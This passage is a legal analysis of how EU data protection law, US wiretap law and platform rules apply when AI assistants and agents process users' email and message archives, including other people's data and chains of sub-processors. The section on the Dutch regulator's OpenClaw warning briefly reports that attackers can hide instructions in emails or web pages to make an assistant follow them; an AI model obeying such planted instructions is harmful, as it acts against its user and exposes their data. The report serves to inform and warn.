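Suppose the summary mentions that Ana's cousin is having surgery. If Ana sends it to her sister, she remains exempt. If she posts it on a public social media account, she is in the same position as Lindqvist and needs a legal basis for publishing the data and an exception for health data. The EDPB uses public social media posts as an example of use outside the exemption.

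The post does not necessarily make her earlier request to the provider unlawful. Roles depend on the particular operation, as in *Fashion ID*, and summarising the mail was a private activity if she intended the summary only for her own use. The request would be harder to defend if she had made it in order to publish the summary.

A self-employed bookkeeper who sends a client's customer records to an assistant is doing professional work, so the exemption does not apply. If she handles the records only on the client's instructions, she is the client's processor and the model provider is her sub-processor, so she needs the client's authorisation to use it. If she decides how to use the records, as an independent tax adviser often does, she is a controller and the provider is her processor.

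The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on agents is directly relevant to her. Its method is to ask what relationship the organisation would have with the outside service if a person did the same task without an agent. The answers depend on what the agent sends or fetches:

- A service that supplies opening hours, and cannot link the request to a user, has no data protection role.
- A service that receives no personal information in the request, but links requests to a user in order to save the context, is a processor.
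- An outside language model that receives personal data as part of the organisation's own processing is a processor.
- An insurer that receives treatment records from a clinic's agent, in order to settle a claim, is a separate controller.

If an organisation buys the whole agent as a service, the company that runs it is also a processor. An agent that runs entirely locally needs no further analysis of roles, though most agents call outside services. The AEPD expects the controller to document each data flow and the role of every company in it.

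The bookkeeper also needs a contract with the provider that meets Article 28. Among other things, it must limit the provider to her documented instructions, require security measures and ensure that the data is deleted or returned at the end. API terms often include such a contract, while consumer terms usually don't. The AEPD warns organisations about providers that use the data for their own purposes, such as security or retraining models. Such uses can be lawful, but they need their own legal basis, and the bookkeeper has to assess them before she sends the files.

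An employee who does ordinary work with an employer's data is neither a separate controller nor a processor, because the employer sets the purpose. If she puts customer records into a personal AI account, the employer remains responsible for them but has no contract with the provider that received them. On a consumer account, the provider may also train on the records by default, which makes it look like a controller that the employer never chose. If the employee uses the data for her own purposes, she could become a controller too.

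The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has received data breach reports about such incidents. According to the Dutch technology site Computable, an employee of a family doctor's practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. A telecom company reported that an employee had uploaded a file with customers' addresses. An employer generally has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. A written ban helps the employer show that it took precautions, but does not remove its duty to report.

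The foundation behind OpenClaw, an open-source tool, does not receive prompts, so it does not store or forward the doctor's email. Writing software that other people use to process data is not itself processing. The GDPR makes data protection by design a binding duty for controllers, but its preamble only recommends encouraging software producers to take data protection into account.

OpenClaw's foundation is probably a controller only for data it receives, such as an IP address that arrives with the daily update check. There is a respectable argument that it is also a controller for the data Ana sends to her provider. The shop in *Fashion ID* was a joint controller although it never saw the data, and OpenClaw's developers chose to send the memory file with every request. That default affects which data leave the laptop, and the choice of data is one of the essential means of processing.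 But the Court also relied on the shop's commercial interest in the transmission, since the button made its products more visible on Facebook. The foundation has no comparable interest in Ana's email reaching her provider, and Ana can change the defaults or edit the files.

A tool maker that relays every prompt is processing data, however briefly it holds each one. When the customer is a business, the tool maker is normally a processor. Its role is less clear if it chooses the recipients itself, as Zed does for some requests, because deciding who gets access to data is an "essential means" of processing, which is normally for the controller to decide. But a processor can appoint sub-processors if the customer has authorised this in the contract, so choosing the recipients does not by itself make the tool maker a controller. It would become a controller if it used the prompts to improve its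 own product.

When the user is a private individual such as Ana, it is unclear whether the relay and the model provider are controllers or processors. The case for treating the relay as a controller is stronger than it is for the OpenClaw foundation, because the relay runs the service, sees the data and usually selects the models.

### The Dutch warning on OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026 the AP advised people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the AP based the warning on work by security researchers. About a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware. Attackers could also hide instructions in an email or web page and get the assistant to follow them. Some flaws allowed an attacker to take over the whole computer. The AP stressed that running the software locally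 does not make it secure.

The AP also stated that users and organisations remain responsible for complying with the GDPR when their software is open source. That is correct for the bookkeeper and the employer, who must take appropriate security measures. It is too broad if it covers people like Ana, since the GDPR imposes no security duties on purely household use. For her, the warning is sensible advice about a risk to her accounts. If malware in a plug-in stole her mailbox, she would not have to report it to the AP, while the bookkeeper might have to report a similar theft within 72 hours.

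PPC Land argues that OpenClaw seems to fall short of data protection by design, because users can install any plug-in and grant it full access. It also acknowledges that enforcement depends on finding an identifiable controller. When the agent runs on a laptop in a private home, the local processing may have no controller for the AP to penalise. This may be one reason the AP asked for confirmation that the EU's AI Act covers such agents. Product safety rules can apply to whoever puts a system on the market, whether or not they handle anyone's data.

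### Whose processor is the provider if the user is exempt?

If the GDPR does not apply to Ana's use, her provider may seem to have no controller for whom it could be a processor.

One solution is to treat Ana as a controller in fact, because she decided why and how to use her mail. The exemption would then remove her duties but not her status as controller, so her provider could be her processor. Recital 18 supports this reading, since it mentions processors among the companies that supply the means for household use. EU regulators have also accepted a similar arrangement, in which an EU processor that works for a foreign company outside the GDPR's scope still has a processor's own duties, such as security.

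This solution leaves important duties with nobody. A controller must inform people and answer their requests to see or delete their data, but Ana is exempt from these duties, so her correspondents would have no one to send such requests to.

Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, found a gap in a July 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so the organisation that deploys a chatbot should answer requests about its inputs and outputs, rather than the company that supplies the model. This arrangement works when a bank runs the chatbot. But if consumers use a chatbot directly and count as its deployers, the household exemption covers most of them and nobody has to respond to such requests.

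Moerel and Storm, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, argue that treating chatbot users as controllers violates the GDPR's principle of fairness. They rely on a May 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce wrote that a company should not shift its own risks to users, for example through a clause that makes them responsible for their inputs, and should expect that people will sooner or later type in personal data. Moerel and Storm add that an individual has no meaningful influence over a chatbot's purposes and means beyond choosing to use it.

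Social networks once argued that users were responsible for the personal data they uploaded. In 2009 the EDPB's predecessor rejected this argument and treated the networks as controllers. Ordinary users were exempt from controllers' duties unless they acted for a company, pursued commercial, political or charitable goals, or opened their profiles to every member.

The fairness argument is strong against a contract clause that tries to transfer a provider's duties to its users. It is less convincing as a way to decide who the controller is, because fairness is a duty of controllers and the controller must be identified before it can be applied. The taskforce's example also concerned inputs that become part of the model and reach other users, which should not happen on an API account that excludes training. Ana has more influence than someone typing into a chatbot, because she selected the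 assistant, the provider and the mailbox, and she can change what the memory files contain.

In *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, van Mil and Quintais (2022) applied the Court's case law to Google Assistant and concluded that users will probably be joint controllers with Google and outside developers. Users' joint control would cover at least the collection of other people's data and possibly its transmission. Their position resembles that of the shop in *Fashion ID*. Van Mil and Quintais consider the rules overreaching and difficult to apply, and question whether the framework is desirable at all.

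Joint control would close part of the gap. Even if the exemption removed Ana's duties, the provider would keep its own, and her correspondents could turn to the provider. But the provider would need to have determined the purposes and means of the processing with her. That is easier to show for Google, which designed the whole assistant, than for a company that receives a prompt from software it did not write.

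The EDPB has moved towards making the provider responsible. Its smart glasses statement says that the provider of an AI function may be an independent or joint controller, notably when it analyses an image of other people to answer the wearer's question. A provider that is a controller should not rely on users to inform the people in the picture or meet its other obligations. The statement goes further than the taskforce did in 2024 because it covers producing the answer as well as later training.

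The statement is hard to reconcile with the Spanish guidance in Ana's case. The AEPD treats a provider that summarises 40 emails for a bookkeeper as a processor, but the same provider might be a controller when it summarises 40 emails for Ana through the same API. One argument for the difference is that a business can instruct and supervise a processor, while a private person usually can't. But the legal test is who makes the decisions, and the provider makes much the same ones for both customers.

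If Ana's provider were a controller, it would also need an exception to the ban on processing health data for every email about a friend's illness, and Ana cannot consent for the friend. The EDPB's statement does not resolve this problem. A strict reading could make it unlawful to offer mailbox summaries to private users at all, which is a reason to doubt that regulators will treat providers as controllers without qualification.

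The case for treating the provider as a controller is therefore strongest for a consumer chatbot, where the company designs the product, sets the retention period and often trains on the conversations. The case is weaker for an own-key setup with an API account, where the provider may well be a processor when it produces the summary and a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes. Abuse monitoring is probably one of those purposes, since the provider decides what to flag and how long to keep it. Standard API contracts typically name the customer as the controller, but accepting that wording does not remove Ana's exemption or decide the provider's role.

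Further guidance may settle some of this. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced joint guidelines with the European Commission, planned for 2026, on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. The UK kept the GDPR's definitions and household exemption after Brexit. In January 2026, an ICO report that was not formal guidance listed the difficulty of assigning controller and processor roles among the new risks of agentic AI. In October, the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, including who counts as a controller, by 20 November. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

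## People whose data is sent without their agreement

One of Ana's 40 emails comes from her friend Marta, who mentions that she has started treatment for depression. Marta has no account with the US model provider and has never seen its terms. She doesn't know that Ana uses an assistant, so she has had no chance to agree to the provider receiving her email, or to object.

### Why Ana's click does not cover Marta

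The case against relying on Ana's consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ana's inbox contains personal data about other people.
2. Under the GDPR, consent must come from the person the data is about.
3. Marta and the other correspondents have not consented, and have not authorised Ana to consent for them.
4. Ana's click therefore cannot be the legal basis for processing their data.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could imitate one person in conversation, using ten years of the lead author's private messages. The archive held 434,085 messages and involved 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented. The lead author sent 38.9% of the messages, so other people wrote about 265,000 of them.

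The second premise follows from the GDPR's definition of consent. A parent can consent for a young child, and a legal representative can sometimes consent for an adult, but Ana cannot consent for someone just because they are friends.

Consent is even harder to get in group chats. Under the GDPR, each member can consent only for their own data, so a majority cannot agree on behalf of everyone. Suppose Ana belongs to a chat with 11 other people, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. All 11 would agree only about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). Leaving out the messages of those who refuse would not fully protect their data, because other members quote them and write about them.

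Ana's consent cannot be the legal basis for sending Marta's data, but sending the email may still have been lawful on another basis.

### Secretaries, spam filters and legitimate interests

People have long let others handle their correspondence. A manager's secretary opens letters, and an email company's spam filter scans messages before anyone reads them. Nobody asks the senders for consent, and few would expect to be asked. If this is acceptable, an assistant that summarises the mail may seem acceptable too.

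The usual reply is that AI providers differ from email companies in scale, retention and reuse. Scale is the weakest of these differences because a spam filter also reads every message, though it only marks each one as spam or not, while an assistant can produce an account of Marta's health over several years. If the AI provider retains her email, a company she didn't know about has another copy, although Ana's email company may already keep the original for years.

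Whether the data is reused matters most when comparing a hosted model to a secretary. A secretary who used letters they handled to develop a product would be breaching a confidence, and training a model on Marta's email is closer to that than to filing it. The comparison is therefore fairly strong for an API account that excludes training and weak for a consumer account that allows it.

If the provider is a controller, legitimate interests is the only realistic legal basis for processing Marta's data. The contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data it is, and Marta has none with the provider. The other bases cover legal duties, vital interests and public tasks, which rarely apply to summarising mail.

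The provider would have to weigh the value of the summary against Marta's interests, including what she could reasonably expect. A short-lived copy used only to answer Ana would have a fair chance of passing this test. Training a model on Marta's private email would be much harder to justify, because she has no relationship with the provider and would not expect it to use her email that way.

Marta can't use her right to object if she doesn't know her data is being processed. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that obtains a person's data from someone else to inform that person, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider would probably rely on that exception, since it would otherwise have to identify and contact the correspondents in every mailbox.

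Because the email mentions Marta's treatment, the provider would also need an exception for health data, and no exception other than her explicit consent obviously applies. If the household exemption covers Ana and the provider is only her processor, nobody needs a legal basis for the summary.

### The Irish statement of December 2026

The clearest regulatory position on people like Marta is the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission leads GDPR supervision of many global technology companies because their main EU offices are in Ireland. In the weeks before the statement, it had raised "critical data protection concerns" with a number of them.

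The regulator's first concern is that an agent connected to email or direct messages can access some of the most private data about a person, on a scale the regulator calls unprecedented. People who write to the user probably don't know that the user has an agent, or that it could access and process their data.

Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. They committed not to train on private communications after what the Data Protection Commission describes as extensive engagement. The regulator considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR. It promised to hold the companies to their commitments and to take further action where necessary.

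This position makes no exception for users who opt in. That fits the argument about consent, since Ana could agree to training on her own words but not on Marta's. But the regulator did not explain its legal reasoning, and a court could disagree.

The regulator was less absolute about special-category data, the GDPR's term for health and other sensitive data. Companies may not use it for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which in practice would usually require explicit consent from the person the data describes. Several companies have committed not to train on such data, and talks on this and other issues continue.

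The Data Protection Commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of training and encouraged users to learn how each company's opt-out works. Ana can use this advice, but Marta has no account, so she has no setting to change.

The statement covers only training. It does not address whether a provider may process Marta's email to answer Ana's request, on what legal basis, how long it may keep the email, or whether anyone must tell Marta. Because the statement does not name the companies or reproduce their commitments, Ana cannot tell from it whether her provider made a commitment. It is also unclear whether the commitments cover an email that a user copies into a chat by hand. The regulator plans to keep assessing AI agents with its European counterparts.

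### US wiretap law

In the United States, people in Marta's position have mostly relied on wiretap law. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the main difference between the federal and Californian rules is who must consent. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or tort. California is one of about a dozen states that require everyone's consent for at least some communications.

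Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits intercepting communications in transit without authorisation, and section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without the consent of all parties. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual damage, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). If nine people in a meeting each proved one violation, the total would be at least $45,000.

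A party to a conversation does not violate section 631 by listening to it, so AI vendors often argue that they are merely that party's tool. Courts have split between two tests, which the National Law Review describes in its account of a case against Google. Under the extension test, a vendor that only captures and stores data for its customer counts as part of the customer, like a tape recorder. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

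The wording of section 631 gives some support to the capability test. The section prohibits intercepting a communication and, separately, using what was learned from it, so requiring proof of use for both would make part of the section redundant. The main argument against the test is that almost any company that hosts data could use it in some way, so the test could class ordinary cloud software providers as eavesdroppers.

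In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman who phoned a Domino's restaurant in California alleged that ConverseNow, an AI company, had intercepted her order, including her name, address and card details. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test and refused to dismiss the claims. The caller also alleged that ConverseNow used the recordings to improve its own services, which would make it look like a third party even under the extension test.

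According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), a court refused in February 2025 to dismiss a case over Google's call-centre AI, even though Google argued that it had only supplied a tool and had not trained its model on the data. A model provider's promise not to train on API data is therefore good evidence under the extension test, but may not be enough under the capability test.

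In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let much of a class action against Otter.ai go ahead. Otter's software transcribes online meetings, and the plaintiffs allege that it does so without the prior consent of everyone present. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Lee dismissed the claims of unauthorised computer access but allowed those based on real-time interception and third-party eavesdropping. All three rulings concern whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether a vendor broke the law.

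Granola, another meeting assistant facing a complaint, is more like a locally run assistant in that it allegedly takes audio from the microphone and speakers of the user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. According to Bleicher and Landis, the complaint also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other participants without an account cannot opt out themselves. The plaintiff argues that the customer's consent is no defence under federal law either, because Granola's purpose was to violate California's privacy laws.

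These claims fit live conversations much better than Ana's request. Interception under section 631 and the federal Act generally means capturing a message in transit, and her assistant fetches emails that have already arrived. A plaintiff would have a better argument, though still a difficult one, against an assistant that forwarded each email to a model as it came in.

Plaintiffs who sue over AI access to mailboxes also have to show that it harmed them. In *Thele v. Google*, users alleged that Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default and given the AI access to private communications. A federal court dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or any concrete harm. The court also found that they could not seek an order against the features because they could turn the features off themselves.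 They have since amended the complaint. Marta could not turn off a feature in Ana's account, so the court's reason for ruling out an order would not apply to her, but she would find it even harder than the plaintiffs did to learn what the AI had read.

### Message archives on the user's computer

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT's Mac app search, summarise and send messages through Apple's Messages app. Wellyanto and colleagues cite it as the commercial release that made the question of third-party consent concrete. The plugin reads the message database on the user's disk, so OpenAI didn't need Apple's cooperation. Apple's end-to-end encryption protects messages travelling between devices, but once they reach the Mac, software with the owner's permission can read them.

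The person who installs the plugin has to grant several permissions, including access to the full disk. The other people in the conversations get no notice and are not asked to approve anything. In a group chat, one member's decision to install the plugin exposes what everyone wrote.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not upload or index the whole history (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). The app stores its conversations on the Mac by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, message content in those conversations can stay in the cloud until the user deletes it, and can also feed into ChatGPT's memory of the user.

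Messages stored locally can still be processed elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* criticises OpenAI for not specifying in its release notes which parts of a conversation the plugin sends for processing. If Ana asked for everything Marta had written about her health, the relevant messages would probably leave the Mac even though the database stayed there.

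Security experts disagree about how new this risk is. In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, Martin Shelton points out that contacts could always take screenshots of messages and upload them. AI amplifies the risk, but Shelton sees it mainly as a question of whom to trust. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, thinks a screenshot betrays a person's trust but does not let a third party into the conversation. He compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thinks that comparison is a little too strong, because the feature is off by default and the user has to grant access.

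Shelton is right that Marta has always depended on Ana's discretion. But Ana has to choose a particular message to screenshot, while with the plugin she can expose messages she has forgotten. This matters most for old archives, where neither of them remembers what they wrote.

### Consent controls in messaging platforms

Wellyanto and colleagues propose building consent controls into messaging platforms instead of leaving them entirely to AI companies. A platform has a record of who is in each conversation, so it could notify Marta when Ana connects an assistant and let Marta refuse access to their conversation or withdraw permission later.

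Notice is the minimum they would accept. They leave open whether access should require an opt-in or allow an opt-out. An opt-in rule would protect Marta better for new messages, but it would not work well for a ten-year archive, because some of the people in it have changed their number, lost touch or died.

The proposal would not have stopped the August plugin, because software that reads a local copy can bypass any control on the platform's servers. Apple could restrict access to the database on the Mac, but The Next Web warns that this would also break much legitimate software. Email is harder still because Ana and Marta may use different email companies, leaving no single platform that could record Marta's refusal and enforce it on Ana's laptop. Notices would also reveal to all of Ana's contacts which AI service she had connected.

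Until such controls exist, protection depends on the person who holds the archive. In their experiment, Wellyanto and colleagues removed sensitive conversations and identifying details before sending any messages to Google's hosted model. They used a paid service whose terms bar Google from using prompts to improve its products, and they destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. These steps took a lot of manual work, and few people would do the same before asking for a summary.

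### Employers' and clients' information

Some messages contain information that belongs to an employer or client but is not personal data, such as a draft contract, a price list or source code. The GDPR does not protect this information, but employment contracts, confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and professional rules often do. The GDPR's household exemption is no defence against claims under any of these.

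Providers' terms commonly require users to warrant, or promise, that they have the rights and permissions needed to submit their input. This warranty does not create permission that the user lacks. If an employee uploads a client's draft contract without authority, the client can still hold the employee or the employer responsible, and the provider may have its own claim against whoever gave the warranty. The warranty also does not affect the rights of people whose data is sent without their agreement, since they are not parties to it.

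The type of account can matter a great deal for trade secrets. In the EU and the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that gives its staff an API account with confidentiality terms can cite those terms as evidence of those steps. Its case is much weaker if it knows its staff paste secrets into consumer accounts and does nothing about it.

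Employers have difficulty controlling archives that mix work and private messages. Workspace administrators can disable OpenAI's Messages plugin, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*. This does not prevent an employee from discussing a client by text and then connecting the archive to a personal ChatGPT account at home. To prevent that, an employer would have to keep such discussions off personal devices.

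This problem also affects conversations between lawyers and clients. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* treats the plugin's effect on attorney-client privilege as unsettled. The law firm would look at whether the plugin processed messages between lawyer and client, whether their content left the client's device, and whether the client treated them as confidential. A lawyer cannot control a client's Mac, so the firm recommends raising the subject with clients and avoiding text messages for highly sensitive matters.

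In US law, attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. A client who connects an assistant to their archive puts their own privilege at risk, while a lawyer who does so may expose someone else's secrets and breach the professional duty of confidentiality. That duty usually allows lawyers to use outside services with suitable safeguards. Before connecting the archive, a lawyer therefore needs to check the provider's terms on confidentiality, retention and model training, and may need the client's informed consent.

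## What users must be told about the companies in the chain

A lawyer can check a company's terms only if she knows the company receives the data. She may need to look up only the model provider if the tool connects to it directly. But when the tool uses a router, one prompt can reach four or five companies, and no single document lists them all.

### One prompt, five companies

Suppose Ana changes her assistant's settings so that it reaches a Claude model through OpenRouter. Her emails now go from her laptop to OpenRouter, then to a company that hosts the model, usually in a cloud company's data centre. If she asks for help with a failed request, a support vendor may receive part of the conversation too.

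RouterChat (2026), a chat app that works this way, names OpenRouter but not the model hosts in its privacy notice. According to the notice, those hosts may retain or use prompts and attachments, and users can control much of this in their own OpenRouter accounts.

OpenRouter publishes a table of the hosts' retention and training policies, with links to their terms. From the table, Ana can see which hosts might receive her next request, but not which one will. If the model uses one of OpenRouter's tools to call a search engine, the search engine's policy applies to that search.

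The cloud company is one step further down the chain. Anthropic processes data mostly in Amazon's and Google's data centres, according to *Data Risks* (Berry, 2026), a note for Microsoft's business customers. Ana would normally have to find these names in the host's list of sub-processors. Support vendors are easier to miss. Ana could tell from the web address that OpenRouter runs its help pages on Zendesk, a customer-support platform.

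| Company | Where Ana can find its name | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The assistant's settings or privacy notice | Ana, or the tool maker if it holds the account |
| Model host | The router's list of hosts | The router, on each request, within Ana's settings |
| Cloud company | The host's list of sub-processors | The host |
| Support vendor | A sub-processor list or a web address | The company that hired the vendor |

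Ana has to act only if the router changes, because she would need a new key.

The terms can also change while the companies stay the same. ConductAtlas, which archives and analyses online terms, reads OpenRouter's privacy policy as allowing changes without advance notice and treating continued use as acceptance, even for data OpenRouter already holds. In July 2026, OpenRouter changed its terms on prompt logging. ConductAtlas says users who opt in now give OpenRouter a perpetual licence to their content, including the right to sell anonymised versions. OpenRouter also offers private logging and states that it does not use the contents of those logs, so users need to check which kind they are turning on.

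### Names, categories and the right to ask

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people about "the recipients or categories of recipients" of their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. The controller must also disclose any planned transfer outside the EU and the safeguards for it. Processors count as recipients, so a notice must cover companies that process data for the controller as well as those that use it for their own purposes.

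EU regulators expect more than a category such as "AI model providers", though the wording alone might allow it. Under their transparency guidelines, a controller will generally have to name the recipients so that people know who has their data. A controller that gives only categories should specify what the recipients do, their industry and sub-sector, and where they are. DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai service gives access to several chatbots, tells users that a "third-party content moderation provider" checks uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. That phrase describes what the company does, but doesn't give its name or location.

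People can ask a company for the names of those who received their data. In January 2019 a man identified in court papers as RW asked Österreichische Post, Austria's main postal company, who had received his. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing. After he sued, it listed categories of recipient, including mail-order advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. Two Austrian courts thought this was enough because Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, refers to "recipients or categories of recipient". The courts read this as letting the company choose which to disclose.

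In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the person makes the choice. It found the wording inconclusive and relied mainly on the purpose of the right. RW could not ask a company to correct or delete his data, or sue it for misusing them, unless he knew which company had them. The Court also pointed to Article 19, which generally requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell every recipient, and to identify those recipients if the person asks.

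A controller can answer a request with categories of recipients only if it cannot identify the recipients, for example because it does not yet know who they will be, or if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

If Ana's provider is a controller, she can ask it which companies have received her prompts, and it normally has a month to reply. Marta has the same right, but she would first have to learn that the provider had her email.

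### Opinion 22/2024 on processor chains

The Austrian case was about companies that received data for marketing, but in Opinion 22/2024 the EDPB applied the same reasoning to chains of processors. Denmark's regulator had asked whether a controller must identify every sub-processor or only those that its own processor hires. The EDPB answered that the controller must identify all of them, including those hired by other sub-processors.

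The controller should have each company's name, address and contact person, and a description of its work, "readily available at all times", even if the processing carries little risk. The level of risk affects only how thoroughly the controller must check each company's safeguards.

The processor has to supply the list without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Under Article 28(2), it also needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another company. That authorisation can take two forms:

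- Specific authorisation covers a named company for a particular task. If the controller does not answer a request in time, the answer is no.
- General authorisation covers an agreed list and later changes to it. The processor must give the controller enough time to object, and if the controller does nothing, the change normally goes ahead.

Online services with many customers usually rely on general authorisation, because otherwise a customer's silence would block a change for that customer. The EDPB expects the processor to actively notify customers of each change, so just editing a web page would not be enough.

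Slaughter and May's *Who's responsible for what* notes that processors had opposed some of what the Opinion now requires. Their opposition is understandable, because a large provider may have dozens of suppliers, most of which never see a given customer's data. The Opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, which could take a narrower view.

Under the Opinion, if the bookkeeper from the earlier cases is a controller and uses a router, she needs to know the names of the router, the hosts, their cloud companies and any support vendor that handles her files. She can rely on the router to collect these names, but she is responsible if it cannot supply them.

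Ana's position depends on the provider's role, which is unresolved. If the provider is a controller, it owes her a notice because it uses her data. If it is her processor, she is in the controller's position, and Article 28(2) arguably entitles her to see the list of sub-processors and object to changes. Her objection would have little force, however, because the provider could invite her to close her account.

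### The Spanish guidance

The AEPD addresses organisations that add an AI agent to their existing work. The agent will often introduce new recipients of personal data, and the organisation must tell people who those recipients are. If the agent sends personal data to another company's generative AI service, the organisation must inform both the agent's users and the people whose data the agent handles.

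Suppose a clinic in Madrid starts using an agent to sort patients' letters, and the agent calls a hosted model. The prompts contain data about the patients, and the provider's logs may show which receptionist gave each instruction, so the clinic has to inform both patients and receptionists. It must also tell them about any change in how long the data is kept, and update its internal record of processing if the categories of recipients change.

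The AEPD refers to the recipients' "identity", which is stricter than the wording of Articles 13 and 14. A clinic that listed only "technology suppliers" could argue that the GDPR allows categories of recipients, but that argument would be weak if the clinic had used the same model provider for a year and could easily have named it.

### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Apple requires apps to get permission before sending personal data to an AI company, which the GDPR often does not. Guideline 5.1.2(i) of Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the conditions for its App Store, already covered sharing data with third parties. Apple revised it on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. Developers must now clearly disclose any sharing of personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and obtain explicit permission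 first. According to Cult of Mac, this was the first time Apple had specifically mentioned AI companies in its store policies.

Apple's rule on third-party AI has no equivalent of the GDPR's contract basis, so an app whose data use is lawful under the GDPR can still fail Apple's review.

Developers have posted their rejection notices on Apple's forum, which shows what reviewers ask for. In *iOS App Review*, the developer of an app called Tenkobo, which uses Google's Gemini, quotes four requirements. The app must:

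- disclose what data it will send
- specify who will receive the data
- obtain the user's permission before sending anything
- have a privacy policy that describes what it collects, how and why, and confirms that any third party gives the data the same or equal protection

*My App Review Rejection* and *Guidelines 5.1.1(i) Help Needed*, from two other developers, quote the same standard text. The app itself has to explain the sharing and ask for permission, so a general line in a privacy policy is evidently not enough.

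Tenkobo's developer had added separate consent settings for AI features, but Apple kept rejecting the app for the same reason. The developer answered the latest rejection with a video meant to show that the app already did what Apple asked. All three developers complained that they couldn't tell what was still missing. These threads are good evidence of what Apple demands, but developers whose apps pass have less reason to post, so the threads are poor evidence of how consistently Apple decides.

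The notices also don't require permission from people like Marta. Read literally, another sentence of the guideline prohibits sharing "someone's personal data without first obtaining their permission", unless the law allows it, but the reviewers ask only for the user's permission. If Ana agreed to send her mailbox to Gemini, the app would meet the reviewers' demand even though Marta hadn't agreed.

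Apple can enforce the guideline because it can refuse an app or remove it from the store. It has no such review for a program that Ana downloads from a developer's website and runs on her Mac. Developers can submit such a program for notarisation, an automated scan for malicious content and code-signing problems. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* states that notarisation "is not App Review". An assistant that sent every email to an undisclosed AI company could pass if the scan did not recognise it as malware.

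Apple also applies the guideline to notarised apps from other marketplaces, on iPhone and iPad in the EU and on iPhone in Japan. An assistant that Ana installed on her iPhone from an alternative marketplace would have to comply, but the same company's Mac program would not have to if she downloaded it from the company's website. The guideline also doesn't cover Windows or Linux programs, which Apple doesn't control.

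### A new model provider under the same brand

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how a tool can change model providers without changing its name. Organisations that wanted Anthropic's models in Copilot originally had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own terms. itelio's *Coming Soon*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, reports that a new switch appeared on 8 December 2025 and that Anthropic became a Microsoft sub-processor on 7 January 2026. From that date, Anthropic's models were on by default for most commercial customers, but off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway and Switzerland.

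Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggests that Microsoft made this exception because Anthropic processes data in the United States. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic's models are outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region.

European customers then got a second setting, separate from the general one for Anthropic's models. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft announced that it would turn on Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May 2026 and in Word that summer, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft states that this setting is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and tells older customers to check the notice for their own account. A European administrator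 who had left the general setting off in January could therefore have found Anthropic's models running in Excel in May.

Microsoft probably met much of the duty to flag the change. It named the new company, gave a date and provided a way to refuse. In the first round, administrators had 30 days between the new switch appearing and the change taking effect. The arrangement also covered customers under Microsoft's data protection terms instead of a separate contract with Anthropic. But customers who previously had to opt in now had to opt out, so an administrator who missed the notice would have accepted the new sub-processor by doing nothing.

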